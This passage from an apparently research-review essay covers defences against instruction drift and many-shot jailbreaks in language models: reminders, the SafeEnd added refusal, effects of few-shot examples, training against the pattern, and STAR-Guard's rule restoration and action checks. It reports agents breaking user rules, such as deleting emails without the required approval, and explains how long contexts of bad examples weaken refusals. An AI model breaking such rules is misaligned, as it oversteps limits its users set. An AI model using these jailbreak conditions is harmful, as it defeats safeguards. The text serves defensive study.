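For the last row, the researchers put the instruction before the session and again right before the question. The reminder with an example did no better, partly because both scores are almost at the top of the scale and partly because the example seems to have contributed nothing. In a separate comparison, the sentence about being an assistant scored about 3 by itself, while the example by itself did not reduce the model's drift. Comparing the last row with the single reminder is also a little unfair to the reminder, which could be 100 messages old when the question came, while the second copy of the instruction was always right before the question.

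Restating a rule works in its favour because the rule then takes up more of the context and sits close to the reply. A repeated claim or a run of bad examples would have the same advantages. An instruction's position may matter more than its rank. On four Anthropic models, the same content about being an assistant scored 0.15 to 0.43 points lower in the system prompt than in a recent user message.

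This reminder's lasting effect may not carry over to other instructions, because the reminder practically supplies the answers. It tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences just before someone asks what code it finds beautiful. The effect of restating the session's original coding goal faded towards the level without a reminder, but a coding goal has no bearing on such questions, so that result is weak evidence about reminders in general.

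The reminder had a less lasting effect in a test of strict output formats, such as a table with an exact header. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the format 82% of the time without the reminder, 95% right after the reminder and its example, and 85% about 100 messages later. With an unrelated but tidy exchange in place of the reminder, the rate was 97% at first and then fell to 82%. The benefit for formatting seems to come from any recent example of neat output.

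### Adding an example of obedience

On the Bayesian account, examples of obedience should offset bad ones. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeEnd, a method that adds one such example. The application inserts a fixed exchange after the user's message, before the model replies. In that exchange, an assistant refuses a harmful request. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights.

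The researchers tested the added refusal on two sets of harmful requests, each after four kinds of long context that weaken refusals. On average, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers in 76.7% of cases without the added refusal and 2.8% with it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 45.2% to 1.9%. In a further test on four models, the rate with the added refusal stayed at about 4% or less, even when the context held 256 bad examples.

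Chen and colleagues explain this by likening each example in the context to a small step of training. In their account, bad examples move the model's internal state away from refusing, and one refusal moves it back a long way because safety training has made refusals so distinctive. They did find that the internal state of two models moved further as bad examples accumulated. But the position of the refusal mattered a great deal, which suggests a simpler cause.

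| Position of the refusal (Llama-3.1-8B) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% |
| At the start of the context | 58.0% |
| Among the bad examples | 42.5% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% |

Simply adding up the evidence can't explain why one refusal outweighs 256 other examples, because the refusal would have the same small weight wherever it appeared. The model may mostly be continuing the most recent text in its context. Replacing the refusal with a harmless exchange would show how much of the effect depends on the refusal itself, since unrelated exchanges produced part of the gain in *ContextEcho*.

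SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds per reply and barely changed how often Llama refused harmless requests (from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another). Average scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by 0.3 points. The exact success rates may be unreliable, because the paper gives Qwen's rate without the defence as 39.5% in one place and 22% in another, apparently for the same number of bad examples. The models are also old; the newest is from the Gemini 2.5 generation. The fixed refusal covers only harmful requests. A developer who wants a model not to discuss prices would need a different example, and nobody seems to have tested one.

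Examples can also weaken a defence. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of protective system prompt. A role prompt told the model that it was a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt told it that its task was to give safe answers. The researchers added three examples, either ordinary questions and answers or refusals, and measured how often the model replied safely to harmful requests.

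| Average change in safe replies (percentage points) | Role prompt, ordinary examples | Role prompt, refusals | Task prompt, ordinary examples | Task prompt, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models without reasoning | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |
| The same four, and one of them again with reasoning | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each model. The paper's summary reports gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points for role prompts and losses of 6.6 and 8.7 for task prompts, but it appears to exclude the reasoning model from the role-prompt figures only. Across all four of the paper's test sets, examples slightly lowered safety with role prompts too. Examples therefore had little effect on safety with role prompts and clearly reduced it with task prompts. In the worst case, adding three harmless exchanges, such as one about the capital of France, cut Qwen-7B-Chat's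 safe replies from 96.5% to 75.3%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce an identity but draw attention away from a task. They tested only one wording of each prompt, however, so the wording could also explain the difference. Their examples all came before the user's request, where SafeEnd's refusal hardly helped either. Developers who add examples should therefore test them with their actual system prompt, starting with examples at the end of the context.

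### Training against the pattern

Training changes the model permanently, so it doesn't have to be repeated in each conversation like text inserted into the context. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and others contained a series of bad replies, which either answered harmful questions or insulted the user, followed by a proper one. The model learned to produce only the proper reply.

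The training changed both the level and the slope of the power law for many-shot contexts. The slope for insults went from −0.013 to 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, so more examples no longer made an insult more likely. The level also improved, since bad replies were significantly less likely on all four test sets when the context was full.

| Acceptable replies after the longest series of bad examples | Before training | After training |
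|---|---|---|
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% |
| Harmful questions from the training source | 54–56% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 78–79% | 96% |

Two judge models gave these ratings, and a range means they differed. The results for the second and third sources are the most encouraging because the training included neither. But the model's context window holds only 8,192 tokens, and for one set of harmful questions the curve still sloped slightly in the wrong direction. Ackerman and Panickssery project that failures on that set would begin at about 256 examples, which would require a window four times as long. Current models have far longer windows than that, so the same training might only postpone the problem for them.

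Training left the model's ordinary abilities mostly intact. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before, learned a new task from examples equally well, and scored about the same on a standard conversation test (7.73 out of 10, against 7.85 before training). In long harmless chats, however, the judges preferred the untrained model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23% of the time. The trained model gave fewer explanations and lists. The researchers think more varied ordinary conversations in the training set would fix this.

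They also tested a simpler measure, in which the application removes any labels in a user's text that would make part of it look like the assistant's messages. Without any training, this almost eliminated bad replies on the three sets of harmful questions, but with insults only 27% to 46% of replies were acceptable. Removing labels can't help an agent that has drifted by itself, because the labels on its earlier messages are correct.

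### Keeping the rule outside the conversation

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the user never pressures the agent to break a rule. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. Many harmless messages later, the user asks it to continue and doesn't mention approval. The researchers built 103 such scenarios, covering email, files, finance and other work, and ran each with a short or long history and with or without the rule restated. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 finished the job but broke the rule.

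| | Rule restated | Rule not restated |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window. Length did no harm when the user restated the rule, which is good evidence that reminders help. But a user who assumes the agent remembers the rule won't restate it.

The researchers' system, STAR-Guard, supplies the reminder automatically. When a user states a rule, a language model records where the rule applies, what triggers it and what it requires, and stores this record outside the conversation. When a new task arrives, a model looks for stored rules that fit and adds them to the request. A second layer then checks each action the agent proposes before the agent can take it. If a rule requires approval, the system carries out the approval step first, or blocks the action if it can't.

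With both layers, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs and finished 94.0% of the tasks safely, up from 76.3%. If the runs were independent, the true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as about 0.6%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the runs repeat the same 103 scenarios. A more detailed comparison used the small model Qwen3.5-4B with long histories and no restatement.

| Measure (Qwen3.5-4B) | Finished safely | Finished but broke the rule |
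|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Prompt reminder | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Summary of the history | 56.9% | 35.3% |
| Restoring the rule only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checking actions only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Restoring and checking | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The prompt reminder, which left the model to find the rule in the history, hardly helped, while restoring the rule itself removed most of the violations. This difference is much bigger than the one Leins and colleagues found between short and full reminders, perhaps because their short reminder pointed to a persona that was easy to find in the system prompt. Restoring and checking together gave about the same results as having the user restate the rule (82.5% and 2.5%).

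Lowering the violation rate may not be enough for an agent that runs indefinitely. Shen and colleagues prove that a violation becomes all but certain over time if its chance at each step never falls below some fixed level above zero, whatever happened in earlier steps. This holds even if the steps aren't independent. A violation can remain unlikely if the chance shrinks fast enough. For example, if it starts at 1% and halves at each step, the total risk stays below 2% however long the agent runs. But we have no reason to expect reminders and examples to shrink the chance this way, so a developer with a long-running agent also needs a way to block violations after the model proposes them.

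### Why the conversation can't wear down a separate check

Suppose a program blocks an agent from deleting any email unless a log contains the user's approval. Its only inputs are the proposed action and the log, so for the same inputs it returns the same verdict at message 1,000 as at message 1, even after fifty requests from the user and fifty earlier deletions by the agent. None of the five influences can change how the program works.

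They can still change how often the model proposes something forbidden. Suppose the check catches 99% of forbidden actions, and over a long run the agent goes from proposing one in every 10,000 actions to one in every 100. The violations that get through then rise from one in a million actions to one in 10,000. The check makes violations a hundred times rarer at every point in the run, but they still become a hundred times more frequent by the end. Only a check that covers every way of breaking the rule prevents that increase.

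STAR-Guard doesn't fully meet this description, because a language model still reads the conversation to extract the rules and decide which ones apply. If it overlooks a rule, the second layer doesn't enforce it. That may be why some violations remained on the weaker models, including 7.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. Developers can avoid this step for rules they know in advance, for example by denying a coding agent permission to write to certain folders. They can't do so for rules that a user adds during the conversation.

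Approvals cause a similar problem. If the user approves by typing "fine, go ahead", a model has to interpret what that covers, so the conversation influences the check again. A button that writes the approval directly to the log avoids this, but it interrupts the user.

Many instructions also can't be checked by testing single actions. A program can easily find bullet points or a deleted file, but deciding whether a reply counts as medical advice or still fits a character takes judgement. A series of permitted actions can also produce a forbidden result, so Shen and colleagues included the final state of each task in their scoring. A developer could have another model judge the difficult cases, but if that model reads the whole conversation, the accumulated text could influence it too. Showing it only the latest reply avoids this, though it may then miss what the reply means in context.

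### Summarising or restarting the context

A summary should in principle remove repeated claims, pressure and bad examples together. Neutral summaries usually undid the effect of pressure in Shnaidman's experiments, but real summaries may do less. In the *ContextEcho* sessions, the coding tool compacted its history into a summary 169 times, and the average change in drift was −0.03 points, too small to matter. One likely reason is that the drift didn't depend on the details of the history. Shuffled text from the same session and text from an unrelated session shifted the model about as much, so a summary of coding work followed by more coding would sustain the drift.

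The evidence on whether summaries help a model follow instructions is mixed. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested summaries along with restated instructions and other methods. Leins and colleagues report that these measures improved compliance by up to 79%. When Shen and colleagues used the summarising method on Qwen3.5-4B, violations rose from 31.1% to 35.3% of runs, but the model also finished more tasks. Among finished tasks, the share with a violation was 40% without a summary and 38% with one, so the summary seems to have helped the model finish tasks but not follow the rule.

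A summary can also lose the rule entirely. The program that writes it usually aims to preserve the state of the task, and "ask before deleting" can look like a minor detail next to a list of 300 emails. Even a small risk adds up over a long run. If each summary keeps a given rule with a probability of 98%, and nothing restores a lost one, the chance that the rule survives ten summaries is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

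This would delete the instruction rather than wear it down, but the user would see the same result. The application can reinsert the system prompt after every summary, so the risk is greatest for rules that a user states during the conversation. As a precaution, the application can copy those rules word for word into a separate list and attach it to each new context, much as STAR-Guard does.

Starting again with an empty context goes further, since it also removes the agent's own concessions. But it can't undo what the agent has done. Just as Menon's trading agents inherited the wrong stocks, a fresh coding agent would inherit any files that its predecessor changed against the rules. The new agent might take those changes as a sign of how the project works. A developer who restarts an agent because it broke a rule should therefore repair the damage first.
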